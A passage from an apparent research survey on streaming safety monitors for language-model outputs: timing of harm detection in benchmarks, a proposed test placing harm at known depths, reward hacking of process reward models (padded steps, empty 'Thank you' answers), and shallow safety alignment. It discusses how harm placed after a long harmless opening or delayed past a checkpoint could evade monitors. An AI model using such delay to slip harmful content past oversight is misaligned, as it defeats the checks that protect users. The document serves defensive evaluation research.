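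Harm may also begin later in WildGuardTest, which would explain why most monitors take longer to flag harmful answers there. But SentGuard flags 83.5% of the dataset's harmful answers after the first sentence, about ten tokens in. Either the harm in most of these answers begins almost immediately, or SentGuard flags them before it begins. Either way, these flags don't show how quickly SentGuard would react to harm that appears after a long harmless passage.

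Yu and colleagues built the fifth set, StreamSafe, themselves. Many of its answers include the model's reasoning, where signs of harm can build up. SentGuard flagged 55% of the harmful answers within one sentence, 90% within two and 99.8% within six, but it had an advantage because it was trained on other conversations from the same collection. Two monitors designed for finished text flagged many harmless answers when they judged every prefix. Llama Guard 3 flagged 59% of them at some point, and the finished-text version of Qwen3Guard flagged 45%.

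On FineHarm, the Streaming Content Monitor stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first tenth of their length and more than 80% within the first 30%. In the remaining answers, fewer than a fifth, the harm may have come late or the monitor may have been slow, and the stopping position alone doesn't show which.

Fang and colleagues selected 300 answers in which unsafe passages were easy to locate and had people mark the unsafe tokens. They then compared where the harm began with where three monitors first flagged it. NExT-Guard's flags closely followed the distribution of onsets. The Streaming Content Monitor and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard raised many more flags near the beginning, before the harm had appeared.

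A monitor's flags can have the same distribution of positions as the harm onsets and still come at the wrong time in individual answers. Suppose one answer turns harmful after 10% of its length and another after 90%. A monitor that flags the first at 90% and the second at 10% matches the distribution exactly, but it flags the first answer far too late and the second far too early. Comparing each flag with the onset in the same answer would reveal these errors.

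### How much late harm do the tests contain?

Of the 813 unsafe answers, 91% become unsafe in the first sentence, and the other 73 or so become unsafe later. StreamGuard missed about 40 unsafe answers overall, but Kavumba and colleagues don't report how many of those were late cases. It could be anywhere from none to all of them.

| Misses among the 73 later cases | Miss rate in later cases | Miss rate in the other 740 |
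|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 27% | 2.7% |
| 40 | 55% | 0% |

StreamGuard could therefore have missed more than half of the later cases, but this is an upper bound. The true number missed may be close to four, as we would expect if the position of the harm made no difference. For Qwen3Guard, which had 64 misses, the same calculation puts the share of later cases missed between 0% and 88%.

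Even a complete breakdown would leave considerable uncertainty. If a monitor caught 90% of the 73 later cases, the margin of error would be about plus or minus seven percentage points. "Later" also means only that the harm begins after the first sentence, so an answer that turns harmful in its second sentence, perhaps 25 tokens in, would count as a later case, as would the poaching answer with its 219 harmless tokens.

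FineHarm has longer answers. The harmful ones average 416 words and 21 sentences, and a little under half of those sentences are harmful. Li, Sheng and colleagues report that the harmful words are spread roughly evenly over the length of the answers. They checked this to make sure a monitor couldn't learn to look for harm in one particular place.

An even spread of harmful words through the answers suggests that many answers turn harmful early, unless the harm often stops before the end. If every answer were harmful from its first sentence to its last, the harmful words would be spread evenly, but no answer would turn harmful late. If harm instead began at a random point in each answer and continued to the end, the harmful words would be concentrated in the second half.

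FineHarm contains some answers with late harm. In one, the user asks the model to sort some numbers, write a poem about the ocean, explain how to break into someone's email, and suggest a breakfast recipe. The model responds to the requests in order, ending with an omelet recipe. This is a good test for a monitor because the harm comes in the middle and is unrelated to the text around it.

### Foresight or readiness to flag?

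A monitor that flags an answer before any harm appears may have predicted where the text was heading, or it may flag anything that looks suspicious. Kavumba and colleagues count the flag as on time in both cases, while Fang and colleagues treat it as premature and suggest that the monitor is reacting to single words.

Detection within $k$ sentences can't separate foresight from readiness to flag either. Let $G(k)$ be the share of harmful answers in which the harm begins within the first $k$ sentences. If a monitor never flags an answer before the harm begins, then

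$$\text{Detection within } k \text{ sentences} \le G(k)$$

Suppose a monitor detects 89% of harmful answers within two sentences. If 95% of those harmful answers contain harm by then ($G(2)$ = 95%), the monitor may have flagged every one it caught only after the harm appeared. If $G(2)$ is 60%, it flagged at least 29% of the answers before they contained any harm. The detection rate alone can't distinguish these cases, and even knowing $G(2)$ wouldn't show whether the monitor made the early flags by predicting the harm.

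False positives should reveal a monitor that flags too readily, but only if the test includes the right harmless answers. Suppose two monitors each flag 90 of 100 harmful answers in the first sentence. The test also has 1,000 harmless answers, 50 of which respond to suspicious requests.

| | Forecaster | Monitor that flags whatever looks suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged in the first sentence | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
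| Harmless answers to suspicious requests flagged | 5 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Other harmless answers flagged | 20 of 950 | 20 of 950 |
| Total false-positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% |

The second monitor can't tell harmful answers to suspicious requests from safe ones, but its total false-positive rate is only four percentage points higher than the first monitor's. SentGuard's false-positive rate varies much more than that between test sets, from 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on SafeRLHF.

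In FineHarm, all but 160 of the 12,837 harmful answers respond to harmful requests. A monitor that read only the request and flagged every answer to a harmful request would therefore catch 98.8% of the harmful answers before the model wrote anything. It would also flag 37.5% of the harmless answers.

The Streaming Content Monitor flags only about 2% of the harmless answers, so it must use more than the request, though it might not need much more. Many harmless answers to harmful requests are presumably refusals, which a monitor can often recognize from the first few words. A monitor that flagged every answer to a harmful request unless it was a refusal could therefore score well on FineHarm and stop most harmful answers very early. It would stop the poaching answer early if the user had asked for instructions, but miss it entirely if the user's question about poaching was innocent. The test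 part of FineHarm probably contains only about 16 harmful answers to innocent requests, too few to affect the overall score.

SentGuard is instructed to judge only the answer, but it also reads the request. In the streaming tests, Yu and colleagues counted both "unsafe" and "uncertain" labels as flags. The "uncertain" label is meant for text that shows signs of risk but doesn't yet contain enough evidence to call it unsafe. Some of SentGuard's early detections may therefore be "uncertain" labels. A product that stops an answer only at "unsafe" would raise fewer false alarms than these results suggest, but it would also flag harm later.

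### A test with harm at known depths

Researchers could measure the effect of late harm directly by placing the same harmful passage at different depths:

1. Collect 400 harmful passages of about 80 tokens, each harmful without any further context. Mark the sentence in which the harm begins.
2. For each passage, write an innocent request and a harmless opening of 800 tokens on the same subject. Make shorter versions of the opening with 400, 200, 100 and 50 tokens, and one version with no opening at all.
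3. Add the passage to each version. This gives 2,400 harmful answers.
4. Give each of them a harmless twin, with the same request and opening but 80 harmless tokens at the end.
5. Run every monitor with the threshold, schedule and hold-back buffer that a product would use. Record whether the first flag comes before the harm, on time, late or never, and how many harmful tokens reach the screen.
6. Plot recall and exposure against the position where the harm begins, and false positives against the length of the harmless twins.

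With 400 passages, a recall of 90% has a margin of error of about three percentage points at each depth. Comparisons between depths would be more precise, because every depth uses the same passages.

In this design, answers are longer when the harm starts later. A second version could keep every answer at 880 tokens and vary the position of the harmful passage from beginning to end, with harmless text on both sides. If recall falls in the first version but not in the second, the cause is the answer's length, not the harm's position.

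The harmless twins need to be as long as the harmful answers because a monitor has more chances to make a mistake on a longer answer. The harmless answers in FineHarm average 216 words, about half the length of the harmful ones. Suppose a monitor stops an answer after scoring four tokens in total as harmful, as the Streaming Content Monitor does, and wrongly scores 0.3% of harmless tokens as harmful, independently of each other. It would stop 0.3% of harmless answers with 200 tokens and 35% of those with 1,000. In a test without long harmless answers, the same mistakes could look like early detection of late harm.

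A harmful answer and its harmless twin are identical until the harmful passage begins, so a monitor has to give both the same scores up to that point. Any flag before the passage is also a false alarm on the twin, and researchers shouldn't count it as a detection. With those early flags excluded, the pattern in the remaining results would help identify why a monitor failed.

| As the harm moves deeper into the answer | Likely cause |
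|---|---|
| Recall drops to zero beyond a certain point | The monitor stops reading there |
| Recall falls gradually, and recovers when researchers remove the harmless text | Harmless text dilutes the score |
| Recall stays the same but exposure grows | The monitor takes longer to react after a harmless opening |
| Recall and exposure both stay the same | The depth of the harm makes no difference |

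Earlier experiments have tested parts of this question. Chen, Wu and Hu varied the position of the harm for *LongGuard*, but their monitors judged each text as a whole, so the results don't include exposure. Cao and colleagues measured exposure when harm started late, but only in video.

This test cannot measure foresight because the twins share an opening. Measuring it would require answers that a model wrote in one go, where the opening may contain hints about the rest. Researchers could have a model answer the same requests many times, sort the answers by whether they turned harmful, and compare how often a monitor flags the openings in each group. A monitor with foresight would flag the openings that lead to harm more often than the others, while one that just flags readily would flag both groups at the same rate.

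Natural answers would also show how much the artificial ones distort the results. A pasted-in passage may begin more abruptly than one the model wrote itself, which could make it easier to catch. Models also tend to signal a change of direction with conjunctions such as "However". Li, Sheng and colleagues found that their monitor attends to these words in the text before a stop, so an experiment that leaves them out could underestimate the monitor.

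Researchers could do some of this without new data, because FineHarm's word labels show where each harmful answer turns harmful. They could sort existing predictions by that position. If the harm begins after the first hundred words in only one answer in ten, FineHarm's test set contains about 128 such cases.

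## What happens when scores of unfinished work are used to choose or train outputs?

Screening can make late harm a larger share of the harm that gets through, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 80 turn harmful early and 20 turn harmful late. A monitor that checks only the openings catches 90% of the early cases but none of the late ones, because their openings are harmless.

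| | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers | 900 | 900 |
| Answers that turn harmful early | 80 | 8 |
| Answers that turn harmful late | 20 | 20 |
| Late cases as a share of all harmful answers | 20% | 71% |

The check is useful because it removes 72 of the 100 harmful answers. But answers with late harm make up 71% of the harmful answers that remain, up from 20% before the check, even though nobody wrote an answer to evade it. A better check of the opening that caught 99% of the early cases would raise that share to 96%. Someone who studied only the harmful answers that got through could wrongly conclude that the model had learned to put harm late.

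Choosing the best of several answers is a stronger form of selection than blocking. Suppose that 2% of a model's answers turn harmful late, and that a product generates 16 answers to each request and shows the one whose opening gets the highest safety score. If the score is unrelated to late harm, the reader sees a harmful answer about 2% of the time. If late harm always came with the highest-scoring openings, the product would show a harmful answer whenever the 16 included one, or about 28% of the time ($1 - 0.98^{16}$). The real figure depends on how often late harm follows a careful introduction. Selecting answers by their openings repeats the chess program's mistake of choosing whatever looks best at the horizon. Value-filtered decoding tries to avoid this by predicting how the finished answer will turn out.

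Scores can only be used to select from answers the model already writes, but training on them changes what the model writes. Most of the evidence on how training changes it comes from mathematics.

### Is the step right, or will the solution end well?

When a model learns to solve mathematics problems, the simplest reward depends only on the final answer. This outcome reward is easy to compute, but if a solution with 20 steps fails, it gives no information about which step was wrong. A process reward model scores every step. In a version from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward for step $z_t$ of a solution to problem $x$ is

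$$r_t = \log q(z_t \text{ is correct} \mid x, z_{1:t})$$

where $q$ is the model's estimate of a probability. The estimate uses only the steps up to $t$, so it is a score of unfinished work.

The first large set of step labels came from human annotators, who judged about 800,000 steps for Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI in 2023. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues note in *ScalePRM* (2025) that these steps covered only 12,000 problems. To avoid the expense of human annotation, Peiyi Wang and colleagues, in Math-Shepherd, labeled each step by how often rollouts from it reached the right answer. Kavumba and colleagues later applied this kind of label to safety.

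The two kinds of label can disagree, as in these invented cases with eight rollouts each:

| Step | Is it correct? | Rollouts that reach the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| "12 × 15 = 170", which later steps often recheck | No | 6 of 8 |
| A valid start to a proof that the model can't finish | Yes | 0 of 8 |

Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team had earlier found that rollout labels were the worst of three kinds for teaching a model to find errors. The difference is largest when a solution contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer. On 259 such solutions to olympiad-level problems, a model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found 1.2% of the mistakes, and one trained on human labels found 28.2%. The Qwen team's own model, trained on examples where rollouts and a judge agreed about the error, found 56.0%.

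This matters for safety because an answer can also contain a harmful passage and end well. A scorer that has learned to predict good endings may miss the instructions for breaking into an email account in the FineHarm answer that ends by suggesting an omelet.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the right way to combine step scores depends on what the scores measure. Suppose three steps each score 0.8. If each score is the separate probability that its step is correct, the chance that all three are correct is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51. But if each score is a prediction of the final result, all three estimate the same event, and the last score, 0.8, is the best estimate. In their tests, the last score worked best for models trained on rollouts, while the product or the minimum worked best for models trained on labels from a judge or from people.

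The same distinction applies to monitors. Keeping the highest score makes sense for harm already in the text, but a forecast of later harm has to be able to fall, for example when the opening about building a bomb is followed by a refusal.

One result from mathematics doesn't carry over easily to safety. Of the cutoffs that Zhang and colleagues tried, counting a step as correct if any rollout succeeded worked best. The safety equivalent is to score a partial output by the minimum harm across its rollouts, and this led to the fewest on-time stops in tests by Kavumba and colleagues. Marking a step as wrong only when every rollout fails may help to locate a mistake in a finished solution, but a streaming monitor has to act before harm is certain.

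### When to trust a step score

A score of 0.75 can mean that similar prefixes succeed three quarters of the time, or that the scorer has little basis for a prediction. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a model called BetaPRM to distinguish these cases. For each prefix, it predicts a probability of success $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which is high when the model is confident in $\mu$. Together they define a range of plausible success rates with a standard deviation of

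$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

With $\mu = 0.75$, a concentration of 3 gives a standard deviation of 0.22, and a concentration of 99 gives 0.04.

The training data record how many of 16 rollouts from each prefix succeeded. Ordinary training treats 12 successes as a true success rate of exactly 0.75, although another 16 rollouts might give 10 or 14. BetaPRM is instead trained to assign high probability to the observed count, which penalizes confident wrong predictions more than uncertain ones.

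Li, Huang and colleagues used the model to choose among 16 solutions to problems that include pictures. They subtracted points from solutions with many uncertain steps. Average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with an ordinary process reward model, depending on the underlying model.

They also used the uncertainty to decide when to stop sampling. The system stops once a pessimistic score for the best solution exceeds an optimistic score for every other solution. Otherwise, it returns to a doubtful step in a competing solution and continues from there. This method used up to a third fewer tokens than always writing 16 solutions, and it improved accuracy.

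A safety monitor could use such a signal to send uncertain prefixes to a better classifier. But even a reliable forecast of a small risk doesn't rule out harm later in the output.

### How training exploits step scores

Reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely over hundreds of updates, puts much more pressure on a scorer than choosing among 16 solutions does. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of turning step scores into a reward. The usual method adds up the scores of the current step and all later ones. The paper's alternative uses the lowest of these scores and gives no credit for anything after the worst step.

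The following invented scores show why the choice matters. A process reward model can give a bad step a negative score.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct steps | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Ten steps that restate the problem, then a wrong one | 0.6 ten times, then −0.5 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| "Thank you." | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The sum favors the padded solution, and the minimum ranks it last. But the minimum favors an answer that says nothing.

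Cheng and colleagues found both problems in practice. They trained a process reward model on Lightman's human labels, then used it to train three small Qwen models on about 8,000 problems. In some runs the reward came only from the step scores, in some only from checking final answers, and in others from both, with final answers available for a tenth of the problems. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with average accuracy on five tests:

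| Reward | How step scores count | Course of training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | – | – | 39.5% |
| Final answers only | – | Stable | 48.3% |
| Step scores only | Sum | Collapsed at update 25 | About 30% at update 80 |
| Step scores only | Minimum | Stable for over 200 updates, exploited at 270 | 49.3% |
| Step scores, plus 10% of final answers | Sum | Collapsed at update 25 | About 30% at update 80 |
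| Step scores, plus 10% of final answers | Minimum | Stable | 53.3% |

For the stable runs, accuracy was measured on the best saved version, so the 49.3% doesn't include the damage after update 270. The mixed reward's lead over step scores alone is also less certain than it looks, because almost all of it comes from AMC23, a test with only 40 problems. The mixed version solved 33 of them and the version trained on step scores alone solved 24. The difference between the sum and the minimum is much clearer.

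With the sum, the model learned to write high-scoring steps that looked like thinking and to leave out the solution. With the minimum, the failure at update 270 was closer to a horizon effect. The model began to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, and the step scores rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues explain that the reward model receives only the text up to the current step. A polite phrase is harmless at the start of a solution, and the reward model's input doesn't show that nothing follows it.

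This happened in every run that used only step scores with the minimum. A different way of setting the reward baseline led to a third kind of exploit, in which the model put everything into a single enormous step. Checking final answers didn't prevent every failure. In one mixed run with more weight on the step scores, the checker accepted long, repetitive answers as correct, and these ruined the model within five updates.

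Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems using only step scores, and rewards rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. Such problems are very hard for such a small model, so the result mainly shows that the scores had stopped measuring correctness. The trained model wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning when the reward model used the last step's score. It wrote very little when trained with a different reward model that used the lowest step score, which they call "vacuous safety".

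Rahman and colleagues observed models splitting steps, merging steps and adding problems that were already solved. Splitting correct steps raises the reward if part of the reward is the share of correct steps. For example, a solution with three correct steps and one wrong one has a share of 75%. Splitting each correct step into four raises the share to 12 out of 13, or 92%, without fixing the mistake. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that writes critiques learned to repeat the same criticism, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell.

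Step scores can still be useful in training. Rahman and colleagues had their reward model reason about each step before giving a single verdict on the whole solution. A model trained on these verdicts averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for one trained by checking final answers.

### Which lessons apply to safety?

In safety, as in a proof, one bad step can decide the outcome. Summing rewards has the same weakness as averaging token scores in a monitor, because harmless text can offset a dangerous paragraph. Using the worst score prevents this in both cases. Cheng and colleagues take the minimum score by giving low-scoring steps exponentially more weight, and Cunningham and colleagues apply the same idea in their weighted loss for harmful tokens.

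The worst score still covers only the text the scorer has read, so it wouldn't help a reward model that stops reading before the harm begins. Training on safety scores alone would also favor refusals and empty answers, which are almost always safe, so developers have to reward useful answers too.

The result with 10% of final answers suggests that developers could use quick scores for most training examples and have a careful judge read only a tenth of the answers to the end. Whether a tenth is enough would depend on how rare late harm is. If it occurs in one answer in 1,000, a judge that reads 800 complete answers would see it less than once on average.

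When they use the minimum, Cheng and colleagues give no credit or blame to steps after the worst one, because a solution that has already failed can't get much worse. This suits mathematics better than safety, since a harmful answer can get much worse. If the first instruction is the worst sentence of an answer, the rule doesn't train the model to stop before the second.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

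Safety training of chatbots has had a related problem. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after safety training in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. At each token, they measured the KL divergence between the two versions, which is zero when both assign the same probabilities to the possible next tokens. On harmful answers, the divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

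The safety-trained Llama 2 7B began its answers to 96% of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but to only 2% when Qi and colleagues made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they instead started the safety-trained model's answers with harmful text, it continued harmfully in 42% of cases after five tokens and in 57% after 40.

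Qi and colleagues suggest that this happens because reinforcement learning rewards a model only for answers it writes itself. Once the model nearly always begins with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no training in recovering from one.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, makes this argument precise. With $V_t$ again for the expected harm after $t$ tokens and $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the gradient, which determines how training changes the parameters, is

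$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{harm}] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Cov}\left(V_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

The covariance for a token is zero if the choice of that token doesn't affect the expected harm. Young defines the "harm horizon" as the point after which nothing can change the harm, and proves that tokens beyond it contribute nothing to the gradient.

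Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 80% of the time and starts its answer with "Sure" the other 20%, and that "Sure" always leads to harm. The first token then determines whether the answer is harmful, so training acts only on that token. If the model instead breaks off at the second token in half of the answers that start with "Sure", the second token also matters. Training can then make this recovery more likely, which it can't do if the model never recovers.

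Young concludes that standard training can't produce deep safety, but this conclusion depends on the assumption that harm is determined early in the output. In the poaching answer, the word "However" at token 220 changes the expected harm a great deal. A reward based on the whole answer would therefore influence what the model learns at that token, provided the model writes such answers during training.

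When a reward depends only on the first 100 tokens, the theorem implies that later tokens contribute nothing to the gradient, because they cannot affect the reward. Training therefore does not directly discourage instructions at token 220, though it may still change later text indirectly because the same parameters produce every token.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a second explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once a refusal has begun, even a model without safety training gives the rest of it a high probability, so there is little left to learn from the later words. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces the problem to gradients that concentrate on early tokens. Models tend to continue harmful text in the same way. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful phrase inserted into a refusal could turn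 the rest harmful, even after a long safe beginning.

The safety training used rewards that covered whole answers. The models refused more often afterward, but the later text stayed mostly unchanged. None of this shows that the training moved harm to a later point.

### Learning to recover in the middle of an answer

Qi and colleagues trained the model to recover from a harmful start, using 256 harmful requests paired with answers that begin with up to 100 harmful tokens and then switch to a refusal. When an answer already contained 40 harmful tokens, the share of harmful continuations fell from 57.0% before this training to 4.5% after it. The model's general usefulness hardly changed.

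Recovery training has less effect later in an answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 9B after 500 tokens of harmful text. Without recovery training, the model refused to continue in at most 1.3% of cases. With it, the model refused in between 47% and 61% of cases on four sets of requests.

Young's proposed remedy shows how such a decline could arise. It adds a penalty at every position where the model fails to return to a refusal. If $p_0$ is the original chance of recovery at token $t$, the penalty raises it to

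$$\sigma\left(\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \mu\gamma^{t-1}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\mu$ here is the strength of the penalty, and $\gamma$ determines how quickly the penalty fades. With $p_0 = 1\%$, $\mu = 6$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the chance of recovery is 71% at token 10, 8% at token 100 and 1% at token 500. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 would keep the protection equally strong throughout, but it would also change the model's behavior more.

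Zhang, Estornell and colleagues avoided retraining. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, their system inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn and runs a probe there. The probe caught nearly all harmful answers at depths of up to 2,500 tokens, with few false alarms. This works because the system judges the text again instead of relying on a decision made at the start. Ordinary monitors that read the whole text also did well in the same test. Llama Guard 4 caught 91% to 95% of the harmful answers after 500 tokens, though it flagged 13% of harmless answers on a general knowledge test.

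Newer training methods have also affected later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports on training in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100, a measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe text rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models.

In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model instead assesses the request and commits to a decision before it starts its answer. The effect of training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision, and fades once the answer begins. This makes the decision more careful but adds little protection against an answer that goes wrong later.

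### Rewarding the reasoning, the answer or both

Many recent models write out their reasoning before the final answer, which gives developers another piece of unfinished work to score. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, compared four rewards on an eight-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek:

- the safety of the final answer
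- the safety of the reasoning as a whole
- how early the reasoning recognizes a harmful request and turns away from it
- a combination of all three

The third reward is a score of an early part of the output. It equals $1 - k/N$, where $N$ is the total number of sentences and $k$ is the number before the first one that recognizes the harm. Recognizing the harm in the third of 20 sentences earns 0.9. What the model writes afterward doesn't affect the reward, except that longer reasoning raises it slightly.

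The researchers tested the models on 500 ordinary harmful requests and on 313 others where they started the models' reasoning with harmful text. They counted reasoning as safe if it identified the harm and turned away from it, or if it contained nothing harmful.

| Reward for harmful requests | Safe reasoning, ordinary | Safe answers, ordinary | Safe reasoning, harmful start | Safe answers, harmful start |
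|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.6% | 79.8% | 52.4% | 87.9% |
| Final answer | 71.0% | 98.8% | 57.8% | 99.4% |
| Whole reasoning | 65.4% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 99.4% |
| Early recognition | 71.4% | 87.4% | 71.6% | 93.3% |
| Combination | 72.8% | 95.4% | 75.1% | 97.4% |

The original model gave 101 unsafe answers to the 500 ordinary requests. Rewarding early recognition of harm reduced that to 63, while rewarding the final answer reduced it to 6. A model can recognize harm in its third sentence and still give a harmful answer, and the early reward does nothing to prevent that. The early reward helped, but it was a poor substitute for judging the final answer. The results don't suggest that it pushed harm to a later point.

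Rewarding only the final answer had the opposite weakness. When the reasoning started with harmful text, almost all answers were safe, but over 40% of the reasoning was unsafe. Unsafe reasoning matters if a product shows it to the reader or an agent acts on it. The combination gave the safest reasoning in both tests, though it left 23 unsafe answers to ordinary requests. Its lead in safe reasoning may be partly an artifact, because the judge that supplied the reward for early recognition also helped grade the results.

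### Has any model learned to delay harm?

No published experiment appears to show a model learning to delay harm because a score covered only the beginning of its output. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) mentions delay past a checkpoint, but as something an attacker who knows the monitor could try. The closest case is the "Thank you" answers in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. The model learned to exploit a scorer's lack of information about what comes next, but it did so by leaving out the solution, not by postponing anything.

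Training on an early safety score wouldn't necessarily produce delay. In the example with 1,000 answers, training on those that pass the check would mostly remove early harm. Late harm would stay at about 2% of answers, because a late-harm answer scores no better than a harmless one. For delay to spread, something else has to reward the harmful part. Helpfulness could do this if the reward counts it over the whole answer and counts safety only over the first 100 tokens. Let $w$ be the weight of safety:

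| Answer to a harmful request | Reward if safety covers 100 tokens | Reward if safety covers everything |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | $w$ | $w$ |
| Instructions from the start | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless opening, then instructions | $1 + w$ | 1 |

If the safety score covers the whole answer, any weight $w$ above 1 makes refusal the best choice. If it covers only the opening, the answer with delayed instructions scores highest no matter how high $w$ is. A model would still have to write such an answer by chance before training could reinforce it.

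Researchers could test this by training two copies of a small model with the same helpfulness reward but different versions of the safety score, then giving both the same requests without a monitor. They would need to compare the number of late-harm answers per 1,000 rather than the late share of harm, which can rise from 20% to 71% just from removing early harm. If the copy trained with the shorter score wrote 60 such answers and the other wrote 20, the shorter score would be the likely cause.
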